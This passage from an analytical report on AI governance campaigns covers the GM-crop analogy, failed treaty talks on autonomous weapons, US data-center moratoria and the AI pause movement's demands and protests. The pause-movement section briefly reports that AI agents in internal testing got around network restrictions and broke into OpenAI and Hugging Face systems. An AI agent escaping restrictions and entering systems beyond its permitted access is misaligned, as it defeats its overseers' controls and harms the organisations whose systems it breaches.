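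Harrison also criticized how AI protesters talked. Slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" require people to weigh a probability, whereas GM protesters had a villain in Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". Harrison advised campaigners to stop blaming an abstract "arms race" and talk about injustice, for example that a few executives were making a decision for all of humanity without asking anyone. Harrison also suggested artists whose work AI companies had used without permission as allies. This advice fits the GM case, where anger about unlabelled food spread much faster than any argument about toxicology. But it may have a drawback that the GM protesters did not face, because some of the people most worried about AI work for the companies that such a campaign would attack.

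Several of the study's premises have changed since then. Harrison believed that biotechnology companies had probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies were spending, when investors valued Anthropic at about $5 billion. Anthropic is now worth more than a trillion dollars, so campaigners can no longer assume that the AI lobby is weaker than Monsanto's was. But some American legislators have since called for various halts, although none of them runs a ministry as Trittin did. Local opponents of AI also now have a physical target in data centers, much as GM protesters had in fields.

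Harrison doubted that boycotts would work because AI companies were losing money and did not seem to mind. The companies now depend more on paying customers, who therefore have some leverage. But a boycott would require people who use AI every day to give up something they value, whereas shoppers in 1999 gave up nothing by avoiding modified soya.

The difference in law is a bigger obstacle than any of these. European officials could halt GM crops by doing nothing, because companies could not sell them without approval. American AI companies need no approval to train a new model, so development continues unless officials act. Campaigners who wanted to copy the European method would first have to get a licensing law passed, and their opponents could block it in Congress.

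## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Since 2013 a coalition called Stop Killer Robots has campaigned for a treaty on weapons that use software to choose their targets. This is the longest-running attempt to win a binding international ban on a use of AI. Unlike opponents of GM crops in Europe, the coalition has to persuade governments to agree on a new rule, because armies need nobody's approval to develop a weapon. More than 150 countries have voted for resolutions expressing concern about these weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. In November 2026 governments agreed only to continue their talks for another two years.

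### What the campaign wants

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives this as the common definition. A remotely piloted drone does not count, because the pilot picks the target.

Human Rights Watch (2024), which helped to found the campaign, describes two demands that most supporters of a treaty share. The first is that governments ban autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, along with any that target people. The second is that they regulate all other autonomous weapons to ensure that people keep such control over them. Meaningful control would probably require operators to understand the weapon and to limit what it can attack, where and for how long. A ship could still carry a gun that automatically shoots down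 incoming missiles, but a drone that searches a town for men with rifles would be illegal because it targets people.

Several founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, including Jody Williams, had worked on the campaign against landmines. They formed the coalition in October 2012 and launched it in London the next April, hoping to get a ban before armies came to depend on autonomous weapons. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, asked every government to declare a moratorium on testing, making and using the weapons until there were international rules, but none of the leading military powers declared one.

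### Twelve years in Geneva

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement that had produced only a weak protocol on landmines in 1996. It has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Human Rights Watch says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this power to prevent treaty negotiations. The convention's members had, however, set an encouraging precedent in 1995 by banning blinding lasers before any army used them in battle.

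In 2019 the members agreed on guiding principles affirming that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", as the group's chair recalled in a United Nations transcript. This let the experts write rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The members' annual meeting in 2025 was planned for three days but lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

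The experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. It affirmed that obeying international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version left out ethics, the design and development of weapons, and any mention of predictability, reliability or traceability.

American officials have long argued that existing law covers these weapons and that more accurate ones could spare civilians. They may be right about accuracy, but their argument about existing law is a poor reason to delete predictability from the text, because a commander needs to be able to predict what a weapon will do in order to obey the law of war.

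### The votes in New York

Campaigners also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. Austria then proposed the first of a series of annual resolutions. Each went to a committee of all the members and then to the full Assembly. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

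| Year | Committee | Full Assembly | Voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The names for 2023 come from Computer Weekly's report of the committee vote, and those for the other years come from votes in the full Assembly. China abstained every year. A fourth resolution won 163 votes in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

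These majorities are less impressive than they look because the resolutions asked for little. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General. The second set up informal talks in New York, after the United States and a few others had vigorously opposed a mandate for negotiations. The third only encouraged "further exchanges", which Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called "extremely disappointing". Fewer countries back stronger commitments. The campaign counts 130 that want a binding agreement, but by September 2026 only 76 had said they were ready to start negotiating one.

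The abstentions in December 2024 were also a warning sign. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained, and less than four months later they recommended leaving the landmine treaty. Ukraine also abstained.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates had to spend the whole week in informal session.

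In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed. The article appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night, the majority also gave up the word "protocol" for an "instrument" that might be only partly binding. Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments were still to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both parts, and by half past three both were gone.

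The final text commits governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by 2026, but governments had not agreed to start negotiating one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that governments had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

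Tegmark has the better argument, because the opponents kept the veto they had used for twelve years. Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but the last-minute objections he reports came from Russia. The American role is clearer in the earlier weakening of the text.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

On the Friday of the conference, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said President Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included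 the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's wording would rule out very little. A human is "involved" if an officer approves each strike, but also if an officer launches a hundred drones and lets them choose whom to attack. Either government could keep such a promise without changing its weapons, and neither could easily show that the other had broken it.

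In late 2025 the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The American, British and French governments had already said they maintained such control. They seem willing to state this as their own policy but not to let other countries demand it. The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by companies. Its relationship with Anthropic broke down after the company refused to license its AI models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

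### Polls that changed little

Polls have found that most people oppose autonomous weapons. The polling company Ipsos asked about them in 26 countries for the campaign in December 2018, and found 61 percent opposed and 22 percent in favor. Majorities were opposed in China (60 percent), Russia (59 percent) and the United States (52 percent). A similar poll in 28 countries two years later found 62 percent opposed.

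None of those three governments has since agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, and in 2025 the United States joined the countries voting against the UN resolutions. Russian and Chinese leaders do not risk losing a competitive election. American opposition to autonomous weapons may be as shallow as support for the nuclear freeze was. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop the weapons when they heard that other countries were doing so. Supporters of the weapons can always argue that other countries are developing them, and that argument has become more persuasive since 2016.

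### Why the landmine method has not worked

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has to argue mostly from deaths that have not happened yet or that nobody can trace to such weapons. Landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs, but autonomous weapons have few identified victims. After a drone strike, survivors usually cannot know whether a person or a program chose the target, and the attacker has no reason to tell them. In 2021 UN investigators reported that armed drones able to attack without an operator had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, but they did not establish that a drone acting on its own had killed anyone. Activists say armies have used such drones in a few conflicts, though ABC News reports no widespread rollout.

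The war in Ukraine has also made autonomy more valuable to armies. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, but a drone that steers itself through the last part of its flight may still hit its target. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Deen tends to treat drones and autonomous weapons as the same thing, which exaggerates how far autonomy has spread, because people still pilot most drones, though new software could make many of them autonomous. Retired generals supported the landmine ban, but fewer would probably now say that armies could manage without drones.

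Everyone knew what a landmine was, so campaigners could demand a total ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that governments have still not fully agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only those that nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. The campaign's own demands add to the difficulty because they prohibit some autonomous weapons and allow others, and negotiators can argue for years about which to prohibit.

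Even with an agreed definition, verification would be hard. A deminer can recognize a mine, but a drone that needs a pilot can look just like one that doesn't, so inspectors would have to examine the drone's software or records of how soldiers used it. At the September talks, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the experts' report should require governments to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Campaigners monitor the landmine ban themselves, but they could not easily do the same for software.

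No government has done what Canada did in 1996, when it invited others to sign a treaty whether or not the great powers joined. Many of the 76 countries that want negotiations do not make autonomous weapons, so a treaty among them would eliminate few of them. A larger group could achieve more. In September 2025, France and Germany were among 42 countries that said they were ready to negotiate, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. But they said so in Geneva, where they could expect any treaty to include the United States and Russia.

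### Leaving Geneva

The campaign wants to go ahead without the countries that refuse. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that starting negotiations matters more than the choice of forum, and that they could be finished in a year. It also proposes a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agree, the UN must call a conference open to every country. A majority is 65 members, and 70 already say they want negotiations.

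So the campaign may have enough votes to force a conference, but perhaps not to get a treaty. The convention requires such a conference to adopt any protocol the same way governments adopted the convention itself. They did that by consensus in 1980, so opponents could claim a veto there too.

Supporters could avoid this problem by negotiating outside the Geneva convention (the CCW), as governments did to ban landmines and later cluster bombs. Norway started the talks that led to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. Løvold thinks supporters now have no other choice. Paul Hannon, who long ran the Canadian branch of the landmine campaign, commented on Løvold's article that there are still paths to a treaty but "they do not lead through the CCW".

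The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons shows the risk of negotiating a ban without the support of the countries that have the weapons. Countries negotiated it through the UN General Assembly against the wishes of the nuclear powers, and 74 had joined by October 2025, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Campaigners reply that a ban can stigmatize a weapon even for countries that don't join, as the landmine treaty did to some extent.

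Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that a move outside Geneva depends on whether the 2027 and 2028 talks produce anything, and on the political will of the countries that want a treaty. A majority of the convention's members wanted negotiations in November, yet they spent the last night giving up parts of their text to keep Russia and the United States on board. Most of them apparently still prefer a weak agreement that includes the great powers to a strong one without them.

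## Local and state moratoria on data centers in the United States

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them. By then the governors of New York and Texas had ordered state agencies to stop approving many new sites, and dozens of towns and counties had passed moratoria. A town council can refuse a data center on its own, whereas governments have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing on a treaty. These halts are binding, and the public brought most of them about, but they restrict new data centers, so companies can keep developing AI in existing ones.

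### What residents object to

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store and process data around the clock. Developers usually describe its size by the electricity it can draw. A 50-megawatt (MW) site typically covers at least 150,000 square feet, according to Cuddy & Feder, a New York law firm. Sites for AI can be far larger. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta plans a site of up to 1,400 MW in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas site meant mostly to serve the AI company Anthropic, is supposed to reach 6,400 MW.

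Residents complain most about electricity bills. A utility that builds power lines and plants for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers. Many sites also use a lot of water for cooling, and neighbors object to noise, bright lights and air pollution. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, treats the national dispute as part of a much older one about which communities have to live beside heavy industry.

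States have also attracted the industry with tax breaks. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection by the research group Good Jobs First that the Texas tax break will cost nearly $3.3 billion. In return, a town gets property taxes and construction work but few lasting jobs. A $550 million project in Jay, Maine, promised at least 100 permanent jobs, or about one for every $5.5 million.

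### Towns and counties

A data center developer usually needs zoning approval and building permits from a town or county. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first cities to ban new data centers for a year. By April 2026, 69 places had active moratoria, most lasting six to twelve months, and four had permanent bans, according to Deseret News (2026).

Later counts range from 54 to 632. The lowest is a count of local moratoria in a July 2026 Bipartisan Policy Center report, cited by S&P Global. According to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), the National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, and most had succeeded. The highest count, in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), comes from a company that sells data on local government meetings and includes places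 where a councilor had only introduced a proposal or staff were studying one. The lower counts are therefore a better guide to how many moratoria were in force, though they probably miss some small towns.

Most local moratoria are meant to give officials time to write rules. Montgomery County in Maryland, for example, put an 18-month pause on permits for sites of 25 MW or more while it worked on permanent regulations. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* notes that many places let a moratorium lapse once they have standards for noise, water use and distance from homes. The law firm thinks those standards may matter more to developers than the pause does.

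Opponents of moratoria can also challenge a local government's power to halt construction. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action and said they had no authority to pass one. In California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data center sued Imperial County over its emergency moratorium. State law allows such a measure only when there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and the developer argues that residents' unhappiness does not meet that standard.

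Residents can sometimes bypass their elected officials by petitioning for a public vote. More than half of the 41 measures in November began this way. Ohio had 21 of them, and a bipartisan residents' group called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments restricting large data centers in ten cities and villages. A charter is a city's basic law, so a later council cannot simply repeal the restriction. In Ohio, if enough voters sign a petition for a charter amendment, the council has to put it on the ballot. All ten amendments passed. Jessica Baker, one of the group's founders, told Ruddock that the restrictions won more than 70 percent of the vote in several towns, including Pataskala and Granville.

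Piqua's voters went further and recalled their mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed Meta's project. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures opposed data center development. His claim that every place but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned sites seems too strong, because Ruddock describes some Ohio measures that only set zoning rules or challenged a rezoning. The industry's record of one win in 41 exaggerates how unpopular data centers are, since measures mostly reached the ballot in places where opponents had already organized. But opposition was broad elsewhere too, with 76 percent of voters in an NBC News exit poll saying they would oppose a new data center in their community.

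### Maine's veto

At least 15 states have considered a statewide moratorium. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, in April 2026. The bill would have stopped state agencies and towns from approving data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027 while a council studied their effects. The House passed it 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026).

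Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, although she called a moratorium "appropriate" in her veto message (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). She said she would have signed it if legislators had exempted the project in Jay, where a paper mill closed in 2023. Five days later the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, about 20 votes short of the required two-thirds.

Mills said Jay had worked on the project for two years and that the developers already had several permits. The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, disputed this, saying that some of the permits were for an earlier project and that town officials had learned of the data center only after she introduced her bill (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Maine lost its moratorium for the sake of this project, but the data center company pulled out in June, within two months of the moratorium's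 defeat (Maine Morning Star, 2026, *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out*).

The campaign for the bill had been large for a small state. Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) reports that one group said it had helped organize nearly 6,880 letters to officials. The campaigners won a partial concession when Mills set up a version of the council by executive order and the state ended tax incentives for data centers. Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause on construction, so the bill may return.

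### New York's order

On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more, three days after sponsors introduced the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul had suggested leaving such decisions to local governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*. On 14 July she changed course and ordered a statewide halt, the first in the country, but did not sign the bill. Her staff said an order was faster, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

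An order also let Hochul choose the terms, and she chose weaker ones. It applies only to sites that can draw 50 MW or more, and developers can still build large data centers in several situations:

- The state had already accepted the permit application as complete before 14 July.
- The site needs only local permits, or routine state permits that leave officials no discretion.
- The site is mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

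Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) advises clients with early-stage projects to consider redesigning them to stay below 50 MW.

The order ties the length of the halt to a state study of data centers' effects on power, water, air and noise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the study has no deadline, though news reports usually say the halt will last up to a year. Officials must hold a technical conference by the end of December 2026 and publish proposals on connecting large sites to the grid by 12 February 2027.

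As of early December, the order was still in force and the stricter bill was on its way to the governor. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that environmental advocates and many upstate residents want the governor to sign it. The bill would add labor standards, renewable energy requirements and separate electricity and water rates for large sites.

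### Texas changes its mind

AI companies are building some of their largest sites in Texas, so the state matters more to them than New York or Maine. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes how he reversed his position before his re-election vote. In August 2026 he halted new connections to the state's electricity grid until developers supplied information on their power use, water use and tax breaks. On 21 September he told the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers until audits of the planned sites were complete.

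*Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions by the regulator in the weeks after a halt was supposed to be in place. In October the agency suspended the permits it had issued since the order and shut down its automatic filing system, according to *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (Sundeen, 2026). Outsiders were able to find these permits, but it would be much harder for them to find out whether a company was breaking a rule about how it trains its AI models.

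Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for the speed of data center construction. She wants a moratorium until the legislature passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

| Measure | Sites covered | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill, April 2026 | 20 MW or more | Until November 2027 | Vetoed |
| New York bill, June 2026 | 20 MW or more | One year | Passed, unsigned in early December |
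| New York order, July 2026 | 50 MW or more | Until a state study is complete | In force |
| Texas permit order, September 2026 | New data centers | Until two audits are complete | Permits continued at first, then suspended |

### Congress and the president

In December 2025, environmental groups called for a national moratorium on data centers, but lawmakers opposed it. Congress has not passed a moratorium or any of the bills to pause AI development itself. Some members who take office in January will be more sympathetic. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, supports a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township and wants federal regulation of the industry.

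The federal government has not made a serious attempt to overturn local moratoria. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws and asked for a federal law to override them, but he exempted most state rules on data center infrastructure. State governments pose a greater threat to local moratoria, since American towns get their powers from state law. By April 2026 several state legislatures were considering bills to override local moratoria, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026).

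### Why opponents won

Opponents of data centers have the same legal advantage that opponents of genetically modified crops had in Europe. Developers cannot build without approval, so officials can block a project just by withholding it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, used similar local powers against gene-splicing research in 1976.

The local campaigns also needed to persuade very few people. A majority on one council can stop a site, whereas a treaty needs the consent of governments that may want the opposite. The industry has to lobby hundreds of councils, and E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* calls this difficult terrain for the largest companies. The companies tried to influence higher offices with money instead. A network linked to Leading the Future, a political fund with major donors from the AI industry, spent millions of dollars on the 2026 elections with little success.

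A town also gives up little by refusing a data center. It loses some tax revenue and jobs, but its residents can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere. This makes moratoria easier to pass, but it also means that people may be less opposed to AI than their votes suggest. The jobs and revenue matter more to a town like Jay, which wanted its data center because it had lost its mill.

Support for the nuclear freeze was as broad as opposition to data centers, but few politicians lost their seats over the freeze. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that candidates in several states have blamed their defeats on their support for unpopular projects. Ruddock cautions that statewide elections rarely depend on one issue, and in 2026 voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. But Piqua's recall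 is strong evidence that a local official can lose their job over this issue alone. Abbott's reversal before the election suggests that governors also took the threat seriously.

Opposition to data centers also came from both parties. Maine's bill had bipartisan support, and the first governors to order statewide halts were a Democrat and a Republican. The nuclear freeze was a more partisan issue, because Reagan and most Republicans opposed it.

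Public pressure therefore had a very large effect on the local bans. Without the petitions and votes, most of these towns would probably have approved the sites or never considered the question. The effect was smaller in New York, where worries about the grid would have led to some new rules anyway. Even there, a halt seems unlikely to have happened without public anger, since Hochul had been reluctant to impose one only six weeks earlier.

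### Whether a local halt slows AI

In New York, developers had asked to connect about 12,000 MW of data centers and other large users to the grid. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. Both figures probably overstate what the order will prevent, because developers often request connections for more sites than they will build and some of New York's projects are exempt. Even the full 12,000 MW is less than twice the planned size of Nexus Hubbard.

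A data center used to train AI models doesn't need to be near users, so if one town refuses a site, the company can look for another with enough land and power. Ruddock notes that some Ohio towns passed bans in advance after watching what happened to their neighbors. Moving still takes time and money, especially if the company has to wait for a new grid connection. A six-month moratorium in one county will therefore mostly change where a data center goes, but simultaneous halts in several large states could reduce how many open in a given year.

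That has become more likely since the election. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. The effect on AI would be much smaller than 45 percent if developers built some of the delayed capacity elsewhere, which is very likely. As a rough guess, if restrictions delayed half of that capacity by a year and developers found room elsewhere for two-thirds of what was delayed, 7.5 percent of planned capacity would arrive late.

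Opponents of a moratorium also worry that construction will move abroad. Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican legislator in Maine, told colleagues that "our enemies are not going to stop putting data centers in their countries". This is a weak argument against Maine's bill, since the state had no large share of the industry to lose. It would be a better argument against a long halt in Texas, though even then American companies would probably try other states first.

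The halts also don't apply to existing data centers, which AI companies can use to train new models. Companies can also find ways to get more out of the same chips. So the moratoria of 2026 have probably had very little effect on frontier AI so far. The effect could grow in a few years if Texas and Georgia, whose governor-elect has also called for a pause, stop construction long enough for companies to run short of computing power.

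### What the voters were worried about

The November results don't clearly show support for an AI pause, though people who want one might read them that way. In the NBC poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish voters who fear superintelligence from those whose electricity bills have gone up. Earlier polls found that voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race, which suggests that many opponents of data centers would also support safety rules. Those polls don't show that safety concerns decided how these opponents voted on data centers.

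Campaigners' accounts suggest that money and local harm motivate the opposition. Jamil Davis, who went door to door in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans resented paying for data centers while officials said there was no money for schools. Hochul gave similar reasons for her order, citing utility bills and natural resources (Brown, 2026, *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*).

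The order's exemptions fit those reasons. Hochul exempted the Empire AI consortium, which provides computing power for AI research at New York's universities, and she has promoted the use of AI in state government. Her order would also stop a large data center that only stored films. A government worried about dangerous AI models would have limited how companies train them and allowed data centers that only store films.

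Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He may be right that local campaigns will teach people to organize against AI companies. But the companies could satisfy many of these voters without slowing AI development. Abbott's conditions were that data centers "pay their own way" and protect the grid and the water supply. A company that built its own power plant, recycled its water and paid full taxes could meet those conditions and still train any model it wanted.

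## The AI pause movement and public opinion, 2023 to 2026

The voters who rejected data centers in November 2026 were mostly concerned about electricity bills, water and noise. A separate and much smaller movement asks governments to stop companies from developing more advanced AI. It began with an open letter in March 2023, and its largest known march drew about a thousand people. Many more people sympathize. In a September 2026 poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too quickly. But the campaigners disagree about what should stop, and few people who worry about AI have joined them.

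### From an open letter to a movement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers included Elon Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own new AI company that July.

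The biologists who called for a halt to gene-splicing in 1974 were offering to stop their own experiments. Most people who signed the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause did not work for the companies training the largest models, so they could only ask others to stop.

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat group. Only a handful of people came to its first protest that May. The British branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, had just two participants, the branch's director, Joseph Miller, recalls in an interview with Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 in total, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising article by Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes.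 PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders.

Other groups chose different methods. Stop AI, in San Francisco, uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, based in London, mainly briefs lawmakers and wants them to prohibit superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which also called for a prohibition.

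None of this amounted to a mass movement. In June 2025 the director of a group that studies protest asked why there were no crowds in the streets, in a Waging Nonviolence article titled *Where is the AI safety movement?* The article lists five things that movements need: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, money and networks, and a political opening. At the time, people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it", and no disaster had changed their minds.

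The triggering events began in July 2026, when AI agents got around network restrictions during internal testing and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Other researchers still at the two companies publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade.

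Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, according to Foot. Miller, who had been warning about extinction for three years, said of that week that "suddenly the message clicks". The insiders did more to cause the surge than the protesters, but PauseAI gave worried people a group to join.

A new American group, Irreplaceable, launched in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions, and that they want to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and get federal laws passed. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists among its partners the Women's March, National Nurses United, and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Few of these organizations were involved with AI in 2023, but they know how to organize large numbers of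 people, which most of the original campaigners did not.

Irreplaceable takes the nuclear freeze campaign as its model. It tells supporters that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This overstates the campaign's success, because the freeze it demanded was never adopted.

### What should stop, and who should stop it

| Who asks | What should stop | Who would stop it | Until when |
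|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, or governments if they refused | At least six months |
| PauseAI | Development of advanced general-purpose AI | Governments, through a binding treaty | People know how to keep superintelligent systems safe and under control |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientists broadly agree it is safe, and the public strongly supports it |
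| Stop AI | Development of AI that matches or exceeds people | Governments | Never |
| Irreplaceable | AI development in the United States | Congress | The public and Congress have set rules for AI |

The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, which is now so far behind the most advanced models that a ban on anything more powerful would apply to many small developers as well as the largest companies. Any law with a fixed threshold would have the same problem unless officials could revise it.

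A ban on superintelligence alone would change the least at first. Companies could keep improving their models until someone decided that the next one would count as superintelligence, and people disagree about where that threshold is. The modest demand helps explain why the 2025 statement attracted such different signers, including Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. But a government could pass such a ban without stopping any current project, which would make it a partial concession.

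Congress could impose a domestic freeze without asking any other country, and many of the leading companies are American. The obvious objection is that Chinese companies would catch up. PauseAI avoids this by asking for a treaty, and da Rui and Fournes agree that a pause by one country alone is "no long-term answer". They want a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verified compliance and a permanent enforcement body.

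Like Forsberg's two-sided nuclear freeze, PauseAI's demand is easier to defend, but the public in one country cannot get it by persuading its own government alone. Irreplaceable's demand is easier for one legislature to grant, but also easier for opponents to attack.

### How many people protested

| Date | Place | Organizers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind's office, London | PauseAI UK | 2 |
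| February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK and groups concerned with AI's present harms | About 300 |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI's office, San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | SUNY Purchase, a college in New York State | Irreplaceable | Dozens |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug | Hundreds |
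| 5 December 2026 | Stockholm | PauseAI Sweden | Several hundred |

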